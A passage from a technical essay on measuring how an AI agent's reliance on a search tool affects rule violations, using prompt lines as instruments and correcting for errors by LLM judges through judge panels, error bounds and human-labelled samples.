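A smaller experiment can use their lower limit, which needs only two arms and no assumption about the sum. If the effect is positive and the behaviour is exogenous, the effect is at least the highest violation rate among flagged runs in any arm minus the lowest violation rate among unflagged runs in any arm. For the judge that flags more readily with the line, and violation rates of 0.30 and 0.50, this limit is 0.476 − 0.317 = 0.159, compared with 0.150 for the simple gap between all flagged and all unflagged runs.

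### Whether the constant-sum method allows an endogenous behaviour

The main theorem in *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables* assumes that runs with the same true behaviour have the same average outcome in every arm. The paper acknowledges that this assumption, together with a valid instrument, makes the behaviour exogenous. It then relaxes the assumption to require only that the gap in average outcome between runs with and without the behaviour be the same in every arm, so the two averages may themselves differ between arms.

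This allows a narrow form of confounding. Suppose difficulty D is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance of a violation is 0.10 + 0.20 T* + 0.40 D, and the agent relies on the tool for exactly the hardest 30%, 50% or 70% of tasks. As reliance spreads to easier tasks, average difficulty falls by the same amount in the runs that rely on the tool and the runs that don't, so the gap in violation rates is 0.40 in every arm, twice the true effect. With the same judge as before, the covariances are 0.0588, 0.0700 and 0.0588, and the parabola still crosses zero at 0.30 and 0.50. The method gives the true effect of 0.20 despite the confounding, with a yes/no outcome and a judge whose errors depend on the arm.

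Under the weaker assumption, the data no longer determine the sum of the error rates or the sign of the effect. Haider and Stephens determine the sign by assuming that flag rates and true rates move in the same direction between arms. An evaluator who already knows that the line increases reliance can take the sign from the outcome difference.

The running example does not have this form of confounding. Its tasks are either easy or hard, and the agent's choices depend partly on chance. If the mild line produces reliance rates of 0.3 on easy tasks and 0.7 on hard ones, the gap in violation rates is 0.39 without a line, 0.36 with the mild line and 0.39 with the strong one. These differences are small, but the parabola now crosses zero at 0.266 and 0.534, and the estimated effect is again 0.268. A fourth prompt would not expose the mistake, because every further arm falls on the same parabola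 as long as the agent's reliance stays 40 percentage points higher on hard tasks than on easy ones and the judge's error rates keep the same sum.

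## Using several judges instead of one

Hidden difficulty can bias Mahajan's method, the covariate method and the constant-sum method, because all three use violation rates to estimate the judge's errors. An evaluator with several judges can estimate how often the agent relied on the tool in each arm from how often the judges agree, without using violation rates. The prompt line is then needed only to deal with the confounding.

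The impossibility result of DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno doesn't apply when several judges score each run, because it concerns experiments with one flag per run. The evaluator can also analyse each arm separately, which allows the judges' error rates to differ between arms.

### Three judges in one arm

Suppose three judges score every run in the arm without the line. Each wrongly flags one in ten non-relying runs and misses one in five relying ones. Among runs with the same true behaviour, the judges' errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. Of 1,000 runs, we would expect 513 with no flags, 199 with one, 134 with two and 154 with three.

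Let p be the true rate of reliance in the arm, and let r1, r2 and r3 be each judge's value of 1 − a0 − a1. The first judge's flag differs from its average by

T1 − P(T1 = 1) = r1 (T* − p) + noise,

and the same holds for the other two. The noise averages zero for both kinds of run and is independent between judges, so it drops out when we multiply the deviations of different judges and average over runs:

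Cov(T1, T2) = r1 r2 p(1 − p)

M = r1 r2 r3 p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

Here M is the average product of all three deviations, which statisticians call the third joint central moment. Squaring M and dividing by the three covariances removes the judges' accuracy altogether:

M² / [Cov(T1, T2) Cov(T1, T3) Cov(T2, T3)] = (1 − 2p)² / [p(1 − p)].

In the example, each covariance is 0.1029 and M is 0.0288, so the ratio is 0.762. Since (1 − 2p)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), it follows that p(1 − p) = 1 / (0.762 + 4) = 0.21, so p is either 0.3 or 0.7.

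If the judges do better than chance, M has the same sign as 1 − 2p. M is positive here, so p is 0.3 rather than 0.7. For p to be 0.7, all three judges would have to be worse than chance. Because the covariances are positive, the judges are either all better than chance or all worse, so the evaluator has to justify this assumption for only one of them.

The covariances also give each judge's error rates. For the first judge, r1² = Cov(T1, T2) Cov(T1, T3) / [Cov(T2, T3) p(1 − p)] = 0.49, so r1 is 0.70. The false-positive rate is the flag rate minus r1 p, or 0.31 − 0.21 = 0.10, and the miss rate is 1 − 0.10 − 0.70 = 0.20.

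Now suppose that all three judges flag more readily when the line is present, with a0 = 0.30 and a1 = 0.05. In that arm the covariances are 0.0887 and M is −0.0231. The ratio is again 0.762, but M is negative, so p is 0.7. With the outcome difference from the original running example, hidden difficulty included,

effect = 0.08 / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20.

A single judge of this kind gave 0.18. The panel corrected for confounding and for errors that depend on the instrument, using a yes/no outcome and no human labels. It also loses little precision. With 1,000 runs per arm, the standard error of the effect is about 0.053, compared with 0.052 for a perfect judge. Almost the only drawback of the method is that it assumes the errors are independent.

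### What the judges must satisfy

In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It assumes that each observer has their own error rates and that the errors are independent given the truth. The usual way to fit the model is to alternate between estimating how likely the behaviour is in each run, given the current error rates, and re-estimating the error rates from those probabilities. With three yes/no judges, this gives the same answer as the formula above whenever that formula gives rates between 0 and 1.

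Kruskal's theorem (1977) gives a condition for such a solution to be unique. Each judge has a table of verdict probabilities, with one column for each true category. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number k such that no set of k columns contains one that is a weighted sum of the others. With K categories, the condition is that the ranks of the three judges' tables add up to at least 2K + 2. For a yes/no behaviour, the ranks must add up to at least six and each can be at most two, so all three judges must be informative to meet the condition.

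That is hard to meet when the behaviour is reliance on a tool, because the judge that Hu, Qi and colleagues tested did no better than chance. If one of three judges performs at chance, two of the covariances are zero and the formula divides by zero.

Independence is also harder to satisfy than it may seem. If two judges both miss reliance more often on hard tasks, they will tend to miss it in the same runs, even if neither affects the other. If only one of the three judges has this weakness, independence still holds because its errors are unrelated to those of the other two. Three requests to the same model do not provide three independent judges, because they repeat the model's consistent mistakes.

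With three judges, the evaluator cannot test any of this, because each arm has as many unknowns as independent numbers. The eight possible patterns of flags give seven independent numbers, and the seven unknowns are the rate of reliance and two error rates for each judge.

### Two judges and the outcome

Another version uses two judges, with the violations in place of the third. Thomas Kane and colleagues (1999) and Dan Black and colleagues (2000) developed it for surveys with two reports of the same treatment, and Erich Battistin and colleagues (2014) used repeated reports to estimate the returns to educational qualifications. The formula is the same, except that the gap in violation rates between relying and non-relying runs replaces the third judge's r.

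These economists wanted to estimate the gap itself, which equals the effect only if the behaviour is exogenous. In the running example, the gap is 0.39 in both arms, almost twice the true effect. But if difficulty doesn't influence the judges' errors, the calculation still produces the correct reliance rates, 0.30 and 0.70. The evaluator can discard the gap and use these rates in the Wald estimate, which gives 0.20.

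This no longer works if either judge errs more on hard tasks, because hard tasks also produce more violations. Suppose two judges never raise false flags but miss 10% of relying runs on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. With the violations as the third view, the calculation gives reliance rates of 0.327 and 0.786 and an effect of 0.174. With a third judge of the same kind instead, it gives rates of 0.290 and 0.667 and an effect of 0.212. In this example, the third judge gives better estimates than the violations do, even though it shares the other two judges' weakness.

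Kasahara and Shimotsu describe work by Rossella Calvi and colleagues (2019) that also combines two misclassified reports with an instrument. The quantity it identifies generally differs from the effect that an ordinary instrumental-variable estimate would give if the treatment were recorded perfectly.

### Independence given what the evaluator can record

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) weakens the independence assumption. It requires the judges' errors to be independent only among runs that also share the same recorded features. These can include the text's length and language, the version of the judge's prompt, and embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's content). Error rates may vary with all of these features. For example, if every judge makes more errors on long transcripts, length is a shared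 source of error, but it doesn't violate the weaker assumption as long as it is recorded.

The features do not have to be included in the analysis of the outcome. Transcript length is used only to model the judges' mistakes, and it would be an awkward control in the outcome analysis. The recorded features also include the outcome and the prompt line, so the judges' error rates can differ between the two arms and between runs with and without a violation, and non-differential error is not required.

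The method first estimates each judge's error rates at each value of the features, using the kind of decomposition described above. It then converts each flag into a number that equals the true behaviour on average, which the paper calls a bridge function:

B = (T − a0) / (1 − a0 − a1).

B is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to a single run. For a judge with a0 = 0.10 and a1 = 0.20, B is 1.29 for a flagged run and −0.14 for an unflagged one. B averages exactly 1 over relying runs and 0 over the others, although 1.29 and −0.14 are not sensible guesses about individual runs.

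One judge's bridge would be enough if its error rates were known exactly. To protect against mistakes in the estimated rates, Egami and Shin combine three:

H = B1 B2 + B1 B3 + B2 B3 − 2 B1 B2 B3.

H also averages 1 over relying runs and 0 over the rest, but small mistakes in the error rates nearly cancel. If each bridge averaged 1.05 over relying runs instead of 1, H would average 0.992. The estimate converges to the right value even if one judge's error rates are wrong, as long as the others' are right. For larger panels, H is three times the average product over all pairs of bridges, minus twice the average product over all triples.

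Every analysis then uses H where it would have used the true behaviour. The paper works through linear and logistic regressions, not instrumental variables, but its general form covers any method that sets the average of some function of the data to zero. For an instrumental-variable estimate with a perfect judge, the two conditions are

E[Y − c − β T*] = 0 and E[Z (Y − c − β T*)] = 0.

The method weights the version for a relying run by H and the version for a non-relying run by 1 − H. Both conditions are linear in T*, so the result is simply H in place of T*, and solving for β gives

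β = outcome difference / difference between arms in the average of H.

The average of H in an arm estimates that arm's reliance rate, so this is again the three-judge Wald estimate, except that the error rates can now vary from run to run.

### Designing and checking a panel

Egami and Shin advise choosing judges that err for different reasons, rather than on accuracy alone. Judges from one company can form a single group. Errors within a group may depend on each other in any way, provided there are at least three groups and errors are independent between groups. For example, two GPT models could form one group, two Claude models a second and an open-source model a third. Human annotators can form a group even if they make more mistakes than the models, as long as they do not see the models' verdicts. The evaluator can also draw each judge's prompt at random from a set of acceptable ones,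 and record disagreement among additional models as a measure of difficulty.

With four or more yes/no judges, the evaluator can check whether the fitted model reproduces the observed patterns of flags, or whether different sets of three judges give the same effect. These checks are possible because a panel of J judges gives 2^J − 2J − 2 more equations than unknowns at each value of the features, which is six for four judges. Egami and Shin acknowledge that passing the checks doesn't establish independence.

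Some shared errors go undetected however many judges are used. If every judge goes by phrases such as "according to the search results", as in the earlier example, the judges agree on every run and appear to be perfect. Their labels measure only how often the agent writes such phrases, and the estimated effect is 0.182, the same as for one such judge. Recording the phrase as a feature would not fix this, because among runs with the same value of that feature, the labels would not distinguish relying runs from the others.

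In Egami and Shin's simulation, the errors were independent by construction. The simulation used 12,973 political advertisements and a hidden label for whether each one promoted a candidate. The true coefficient for the difference between Facebook and television was 1.314. A majority vote of the three best labels gave an average error of 0.186, and its 95% intervals contained the truth in 1.8% of 500 simulations. With the same labels, the new method had an average error of 0.002, and its intervals contained the truth 94.8% of the time. Even with 15 labels, the majority vote's intervals contained the truth only 53.8% of the time.

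A test on real data is more informative about the assumption. It used 1,412 online complaints in China to examine whether local officials were less likely to pass a complaint up to their superiors if it accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. Expert labels for every complaint gave a coefficient of −1.039. Labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 or Llama-4 alone gave coefficients between −1.869 and −0.388, and combining the three gave −0.844. Over 500 resamples of the data, the combined method's 95% intervals contained the expert coefficient 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% to 57.2% for the single models.

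86% is a large improvement but still short of 95%. The shortfall could come from errors that the judges still shared after controlling for the recorded features, especially since two of the three were GPT models.

### How much judges' errors have in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly known connection between them. Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that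 their errors are independent.

The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to yes/no flags, because two judges who are both wrong about a flag always agree. The relevant measure for flags is how often the judges are wrong on the same runs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, which judged how one sentence relates to another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The correlation of errors between pairs of models averaged 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On a task with two possible answers, the average correlation was 0.33.

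Kohli's results also bear on Egami and Shin's remedy. To see how much of the correlation came from some items being harder, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of it. Text embeddings may explain more of the correlation, but the evaluator can't assume that they explain nearly all of it.

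To see how correlated errors affect the three-judge formula, suppose each judge has error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 in both arms. Suppose also that in a random share of runs, all three return one judge's verdict, whether right or wrong. That share equals the correlation between any two judges' errors among runs with the same true behaviour.

| Correlation of errors | Reliance rate found without the line | Reliance rate found with the line | Effect found |
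|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.297 | 0.659 | 0.221 |
| 0.4 | 0.298 | 0.633 | 0.239 |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.590 | 0.286 |

In the last row, three judges are no better than one, and the estimate is the uncorrected Wald estimate. In the intermediate rows, the judges' shared errors make them look more accurate than they are. At a correlation of 0.4, each judge appears to miss about 10% of the runs in which the agent relied on the tool, instead of 20%. The bias is worse for rare behaviours. If the agent relied on the tool in only 5% of runs, the same judges and the same correlation would give an estimated rate of 9%.

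*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) provides data for testing whether real judges' errors are independent. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 each judged whether 1,000 texts were toxic, and experts found that 65% were. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic texts, compared with the 4.5% expected if they had erred independently at their individual rates. All three also wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless texts, compared with an expected 0.3%.

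The three-judge formula, applied to the frequencies of the eight flag patterns, gives a toxicity rate of 51%, about five standard errors below the true rate. It also estimates GPT-4's miss rate at 3%, when the true figure was 20.5%. Nothing in the flags would have warned the evaluator, because all the estimated rates are possible. This test uses no text features, so it counts against plain independence but not against Egami and Shin's weaker version. Still, detecting toxicity is the kind of task that safety judges do.

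### Modelling the dependence

Some recent methods try to estimate the dependence between judges along with everything else. Egami and Shin mention an extension of the Dawid-Skene model by Adam Bouyamourn and Arthur Spirling (2026), who also set out conditions for combining correlated labels. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), use Ising models, which include a term for each pair of judges that makes agreement more or less likely. They prove that even when every judge does better than chance, a method that assumes independence can keep making a constant fraction of errors, because it treats shared mistakes as strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From Many Voices to One*, try to separate an answer's true quality from other things that influence several judges at once, such as its length.

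These models replace independence with an assumption about the form of the dependence, and fitting them uses up the equations that could have tested that assumption. With four judges, there are six spare equations per arm and six pairs of judges. Adding one unknown per pair, the same for relying and non-relying runs, therefore leaves no equations for testing. If the dependence can differ between the two kinds of run, there are more unknowns than equations. The methods are also designed mainly to label individual items well, whereas the Wald estimate needs accurate rates in each arm.

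### Limits that allow any dependence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that without assumptions about how the judges' errors are related, flags alone cannot narrow down how common a behaviour is, however many judges there are. The data could always have come from judges that flag relying and non-relying runs in exactly the same way, in which case any rate from 0 to 100% is possible. Assuming that relying runs get at least as many flags as others doesn't help, because it still allows the judges to flag both kinds of run in the same way.

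Limits on each judge's error rates do help. If a judge's false-positive rate is at most A0 and its miss rate at most A1, and it flags a share f of the runs in an arm, then

(f − A0) / (1 − A0) ≤ p ≤ f / (1 − A1).

Suppose the evaluator knows only that a judge's false-positive rate is at most 0.10 and its false-negative rate at most 0.20 in each arm. A flag rate of 0.31 without the line then implies a reliance rate between 0.23 and 0.39, and a flag rate of 0.59 with the line implies one between 0.54 and 0.74. The first stage is therefore between 0.16 and 0.50, and the effect is between 0.16 and 0.51. The range is wide because the error rates can now differ between arms in any way within these limits.

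With several judges, the evaluator can calculate a range for the reliance rate from each one and keep the values that all the ranges share. A better judge, with error rates of at most 0.05 and 0.10 and flag rates of 0.305 and 0.645, would by itself narrow the range for the effect to between 0.18 and 0.28. Adding weaker judges may then not narrow it further. In the toxicity data, GPT-4's known error rates put the share of toxic texts between 49.7% and 70.7%, and the other two models did not narrow that range, even when Chen and colleagues used the full pattern of flags.

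A panel helps more if some combination of verdicts is especially reliable. If at least 95% of the runs that two trusted judges both flag are relying runs, the reliance rate is at least 0.95 times the share of runs that both flag. The evaluator must choose such combinations before looking at the main data, or allow for having searched through many of them. The evaluator must also keep each judge's verdict, not just the number of votes. Using only the average number of votes and the models' average error rates widens the range in the toxicity data to 34.8–73.1%.

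These limits have to come from outside the panel, normally from human-labelled runs. Labelling only a sample leaves the limits uncertain. When Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4's measured error rates with cautious ones that allowed for sampling error, the range for toxicity widened from 49.7–70.7% to 46.8–74.4%.

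## Human labels in each arm, and designs that avoid the problem

The limits on a panel's errors have to come from human labels, and an evaluator who has labels can use them more directly to estimate the first stage of the Wald estimate. This is the only part that involves the judge, and it requires only the share of runs with the true behaviour in each arm. A random sample of human labels from each arm can estimate both shares. The calculation assumes nothing about the judge's errors, so they may depend on the prompt line, on difficulty or on violations in the transcript.

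### Correcting each arm separately

The judge's flags are still useful, because they cover every run. For each arm, the evaluator calculates

reliance rate = flag rate in all runs + average of (human label − flag) in the labelled runs.

The difference in brackets is −1 for a false flag, +1 for a miss and 0 if the judge was right, so its average is the correction to the flag rate.

The judge that flags more readily when the line is present makes errors in both directions. Among 1,000 labelled runs with the line, it misses 35 of the 700 relying runs and wrongly flags 90 of the 300 others. The human label minus the judge's flag therefore averages −0.055, and adding this to the flag rate of 0.755 gives 0.70. Among 1,000 labelled runs without the line, it misses 60 and wrongly flags 70, so the correction is −0.01 and 0.31 becomes 0.30. The first stage is again 0.40 and the effect is 0.08 / 0.40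 = 0.20, with hidden difficulty still in the example.

Survey statisticians have used this formula, which they call the difference estimator, since the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference, after a 2023 article by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the two are identical and warns about a mistake that is easy to make in experiments. If the evaluator pools the labels from both arms and calculates a single average difference, the same number is added to both flag rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the error in the estimate stays the same however many labels the evaluator collects.

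The evaluator could instead use the labels to estimate a0 and a1 and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. This also works if each arm has its own error rates. Sharing them between arms makes the estimate worse:

| Correction | First stage found | Effect found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.18 |
| One average difference for both arms | 0.445 | 0.18 |
| One pair of error rates for both arms (0.16 and 0.095) | 0.597 | 0.134 |
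| Error rates from runs without the line (0.10 and 0.20) | 0.636 | 0.126 |
| Error rates from another benchmark (0.04 and 0.08) | 0.506 | 0.158 |
| Average difference or error rates for each arm | 0.40 | 0.20 |

When the measured first stage is already too large, correcting both arms with the same error rates makes it even larger. This kind of correction also enlarged the false gap between models in Fiedler's test.

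Borrowed error rates are safe to use if the judge's errors depend on the truth in the same way in both datasets. Lee and colleagues show that a borrowed average difference also requires the behaviour to be equally common in both. Fiedler calls the first kind of calibration judge-centric and the second model-centric. Even when a judge has constant error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, its average difference is −0.01 without the line and +0.11 with it, because the agent relies on the tool more often with the line. A single pooled correction would leave the estimate at 0.286.

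Mozer recommends comparing the average differences between arms as a check. For the judge in the table, these averages differ by 0.045. With 500 labels per arm, that is only twice the standard error, so a test at the 5% level would miss the difference about half the time. Correcting each arm separately is safer, whatever the test shows.

### A known sampling rule

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a more general version called design-based supervised learning. It starts by fitting a model that predicts the human label from the judge's verdict and anything else on record. Write g for the prediction, π for the probability with which the evaluator chose a run for labelling, and R for whether a person labelled it (1 or 0). Each run then gets the value

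g + (R/π)(T* − g).

If the evaluator labels one run in ten, each labelled run's error (its label minus its prediction) is multiplied by ten to account for the nine unlabelled runs. Adding these weighted errors to the predictions and averaging over all runs gives an estimate that converges to the true rate even if the predictions are bad, provided that the model predicting each run's label was fitted without that label. If the prediction g is the judge's flag and every run is equally likely to be labelled, this is the difference estimator.

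In the 2023 paper, the mismeasured variable is the outcome. Egami and Shin give the version for a mismeasured cause. For the Wald estimate, this means averaging these values in each arm and subtracting one average from the other.

The method assumes that every run had a known, nonzero chance of being labelled and that the labels are correct. That chance may depend on the arm, the flag or the outcome, as long as the evaluator knows it. The label-free methods need neither assumption, but they all restrict the judges' errors, which this method does not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged runs, which violates the first assumption because unflagged runs had no chance of being labelled, so any misses among them stay hidden. The assumption also fails when staff label runs because they looked odd or drew a complaint, since nobody knows how likely each run was to be chosen.

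Labelling flagged runs at a higher rate than unflagged ones can save labels when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the agent relies on the tool in 5% of runs, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a false-negative rate of 0.20. The judge then flags 13.5% of runs, and most of the uncertainty is about which of those flags are right. If 40% of the labels go to flagged runs instead of 13.5%, the evaluator needs about 38% fewer labels for the same precision. In the running example, where reliance is common, this would save almost no labels.

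Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one test, a language model identified misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. Its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9.0 percentage points on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials. With 100 expert labels, the corrected intervals contained the true share in 96.2% of trials, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 with the expert labels alone, so using a poor judge did no harm but saved hardly any labels.

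*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the predictions must not come from a model trained on the same data that the evaluator then analyses, or the errors will look too small and the intervals will be too narrow. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's instructions until its scores fit the human labels makes the same mistake, and should tune the judge on separate runs. The judge must also stay the same throughout. Mozer points out that providers update their models without notice, so different versions of the judge may have scored the labelled and unlabelled runs.

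Recent work extends these methods. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) kept a model's probability for each category instead of only its top choice. With the same human labels, this reduced the error of corrected regression coefficients by 3.4% to 20.8% across three models and three datasets. The reduction was smaller, at most 4.1%, when a fitted model supplied the predictions. *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) uses sparse human ratings in a randomised experiment to estimate how an intervention changes the whole distribution of ratings.

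### How many labels, and how many runs

With 500 labels per arm, the ways of estimating the first stage differ in precision. These are the standard errors that come from the labelling, if the judge has flagged a very large number of runs:

| Method, applied to each arm | Standard error of the first stage |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.029 |
| Estimated error rates | 0.030 |
| Flag rate plus average difference | 0.022 |
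| The same, with a tuned weight on the flags | 0.021 |

The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the flags only as far as they improve precision, with a weight of about 0.7 in this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes/no labels no standard method is more precise in large samples. They also prove that correcting through estimated error rates is less precise than adding the average difference, unless the judge is perfect. In their test on human preferences between chatbots, with a tenth of the comparisons labelled by people, the average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the tuned version and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for the error-rate correction.

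The error-rate correction can be less precise than discarding the judge's scores, as in the table. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven judges they tested on similar chatbot data, but not for GPT-4.1-mini on an easier benchmark.

All these figures concern the first stage, which is usually the less uncertain half of the Wald estimate. With 5,000 runs per arm, the outcome difference of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.010, or 12% of its size. The first stage of 0.40 has one of 0.022, or 6%. Taking account of the runs that both halves share, the variance of the estimated effect in this example is approximately

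2.6 / (runs per arm) + 0.063 / (labels per arm).

| Runs per arm | Labels per arm | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.052 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.034 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.025 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.020 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 0.016 |

With 5,000 runs and 500 labels, doubling the labels reduces the standard error by 5%, while doubling the runs reduces it by 23%. If a label costs as much as a run, labelling about one run in six is the cheapest way to reach a given precision. If a label costs 25 times as much as a run, the cheapest share is about one in 32.

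With 5,000 runs and 500 labels per arm, the judge's flags reduce the standard error only from 0.027 to 0.025. They help more when labels are very scarce. With 100 labels per arm, they reduce it from 0.040 to 0.034.

Errors in the first stage distort the estimate in proportion to the effect, so labels matter even less when the effect is small. Mahajan's method, by contrast, breaks down when the effect is small. First-stage errors can still be a problem if the line barely changes the agent's behaviour. If the true first stage were 0.05, a standard error of 0.022 would make the ratio very unstable, and a stronger prompt would help more than further labels.

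Most of the uncertainty comes from the outcomes, so reducing their noise would help. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) does this with a language model's calibrated predictions of the outcome. Before each run, the evaluator would have a model predict the chance of a violation from the task alone, then analyse the variation that the prediction doesn't explain. In the running example, even a perfect prediction of difficulty would improve precision only as much as adding about 23% more runs, because most of the variation is due to chance. Running every task once in each arm would give the same improvement without a prediction, because the task's difficulty cancels when the arms are compared.

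### When the human labels are wrong

Every correction so far assumes that the human labels are correct. If they aren't, the method removes the judge's errors but not the labellers'. For example, if labellers wrongly mark 5% of non-relying runs as relying and miss 10% of relying ones in both arms, the corrected first stage is 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 and the estimated effect is 0.235. If the labellers' error rates differ between the arms, the estimate can be wrong in either direction, as it can when the judge's error rates differ.

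This is a serious concern for reliance on a tool, because a person reading a single transcript can only guess whether the agent relied on it. A second run without the tool's output may give a better label. Hu, Qi and colleagues made this kind of comparison with written procedures. If the agent's sampling is random, its actions can also change by chance, so each check may need several repetitions, but this takes a few runs instead of an expert's time.

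For behaviours that need human judgment, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose checking some of the labels. Ordinary coders label a random sample of items, and an expert adjudicates a random part of that sample. In its simplest form, applied to one arm, the corrected rate is

flag rate + average of (coder − flag) + average of (expert − coder),

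with the first average over all items the coders labelled and the second over those the expert saw. For the labellers above, the arm with the line gives 0.755 − 0.11 + 0.055 = 0.70. The full method replaces the coder's label with a prediction of the expert's verdict, based on both coders' labels and the other records.

A majority vote among coders cannot replace expert adjudication. In Chew and Williams's simulations, coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items. Methods that treated the labels from the classifier, one coder or the coders' majority as correct understated a true coefficient of 1 by between 0.41 and 0.85, and their 95% intervals never contained the true value. When an expert adjudicated part of the sample, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Adding the coders' labels to the expert's verdicts improved precision, except when the coders and the classifier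 were both poor and the expert saw only a tenth of the sample.

Chew and Williams suggest having coders label 10–20% of items and an expert adjudicate 10–25% of those. The expert should see a larger share of the items on which coders disagree, but also some on which they agree, since coders can agree on a wrong label. The expert's errors remain in the result. When people can reasonably interpret a concept in different ways, the method estimates the result that the expert's procedure would give.

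### Hiding the prompt line

An evaluator can also try to prevent the judge's errors from depending on the line. The simplest step is to delete the line from the transcript, along with any passage in which the agent quotes or mentions it. For the judge that treats the line as evidence of reliance, this is enough to make the error rates equal in both arms. That judge errs only on ambiguous transcripts, which make up one in five, so its two error rates then sum to 0.20. The Wald estimate is 0.08 / (0.80 × 0.40) = 0.25, which the evaluator can at least use as an upper limit.

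The wording of the transcript may still reveal the line. In Mozer's example, a writing course teaches students to produce more structured essays, which a language model may score more reliably than other students' essays. Hiding who took the course would not change that. The same problem arises if an agent writes "according to the search results" more often when the line is present. The evaluator could show the judge only the tool's output and the agent's actions, without its commentary, but this would sometimes remove real evidence of reliance.

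To test whether the hiding has worked, the evaluator gives the edited transcripts to another model and asks it to guess the arm. A model that recognised reliance perfectly would be right 70% of the time even if nothing else revealed the arm, so the comparison must be among runs with the same human label. If the model does better there than always guessing the same arm, something other than reliance still distinguishes the arms. It could be the agent's style, or the mix of tasks among the relying runs, which editing the transcripts cannot balance.

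Hiding the line from the human labellers matters more than hiding it from the judge, because the human labels are used to correct the judge's errors, while any errors in those labels go uncorrected.

### Reading the behaviour from logs

If software records the behaviour, such as a call to the search tool, the evaluator needs neither a judge nor labels. But replacing reliance with tool calls changes the question and can invalidate the instrument. Suppose the agent calls the tool in 90% of runs without the line and 95% with it, while reliance still rises from 30% to 70%. Dividing the 0.08 difference in violation rates by the 0.05 difference in call rates gives an effect of 1.6, but a change in probability cannot exceed 1. The line mostly changed how the agent used results it would have requested anyway, and in those runs it affected violations without changing whether the agent called the tool.

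Logs are more useful as a supplement to human labels. A run without a call cannot be a relying run, so the evaluator can record it as 0 and use all the labels on runs with a call.

Reliance and outcomes can also be measured on separate runs. An evaluator could plant false but recognisable content in the tool's output for a random sample of tasks in each arm, use a program to check whether that content reaches the answer, and calculate the outcome difference from the untouched runs. This works only if agents adopt false content as readily as they rely on genuine results, and an agent that suspects the content is false may not.

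### Randomising the behaviour

The most direct way to deal with confounding is to randomise the cause itself. An evaluator cannot force an agent to rely on a tool, but can remove the tool in a random half of the runs. In the running example, the violation rate is 0.36 with the tool and the ordinary prompt, and 0.30 without the tool, so removing the tool would prevent 6 violations per 100 runs. An operator deciding whether to keep the tool needs only this comparison, which requires no judge, labels or prompt line.

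To estimate the effect of reliance, the evaluator still has to divide by a reliance rate, but only has to estimate that rate in the arm with the tool, because reliance is zero in the other. If the arm with the tool also has the encouraging line, the calculation is (0.44 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.20. With 5,000 runs per arm and 500 labels in the arm with the tool, the standard error is about 0.014, compared with 0.025 for the prompt-line experiment. The prompt-line experiment would need more than three times as many runs and labels to reach 0.014.

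Removing the tool changes more than reliance. It also prevents any violations caused by the queries themselves, and the agent may refuse tasks or guess when it would otherwise have searched. A narrower experiment keeps the tool and randomly delivers or withholds its output after the agent has made a call. Both groups have then sent the same first query. By the definition of reliance, withholding the output changes nothing in runs where the agent would not have relied on it, so any difference in violations comes from runs where it would have. But the agent may treat the missing output as a fault and try again, in which case the experiment measures the effect of a failed search.

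Many behaviours, such as sycophancy and deception, cannot be turned off in a random half of runs the way a search tool can be disconnected. The evaluator usually has to encourage or discourage them through the prompt. They can then use human labels to correct the first stage, but cannot tell from those labels whether the prompt affected the outcome in some other way.

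## Whether a prompt is a valid instrument, and whose effect it measures

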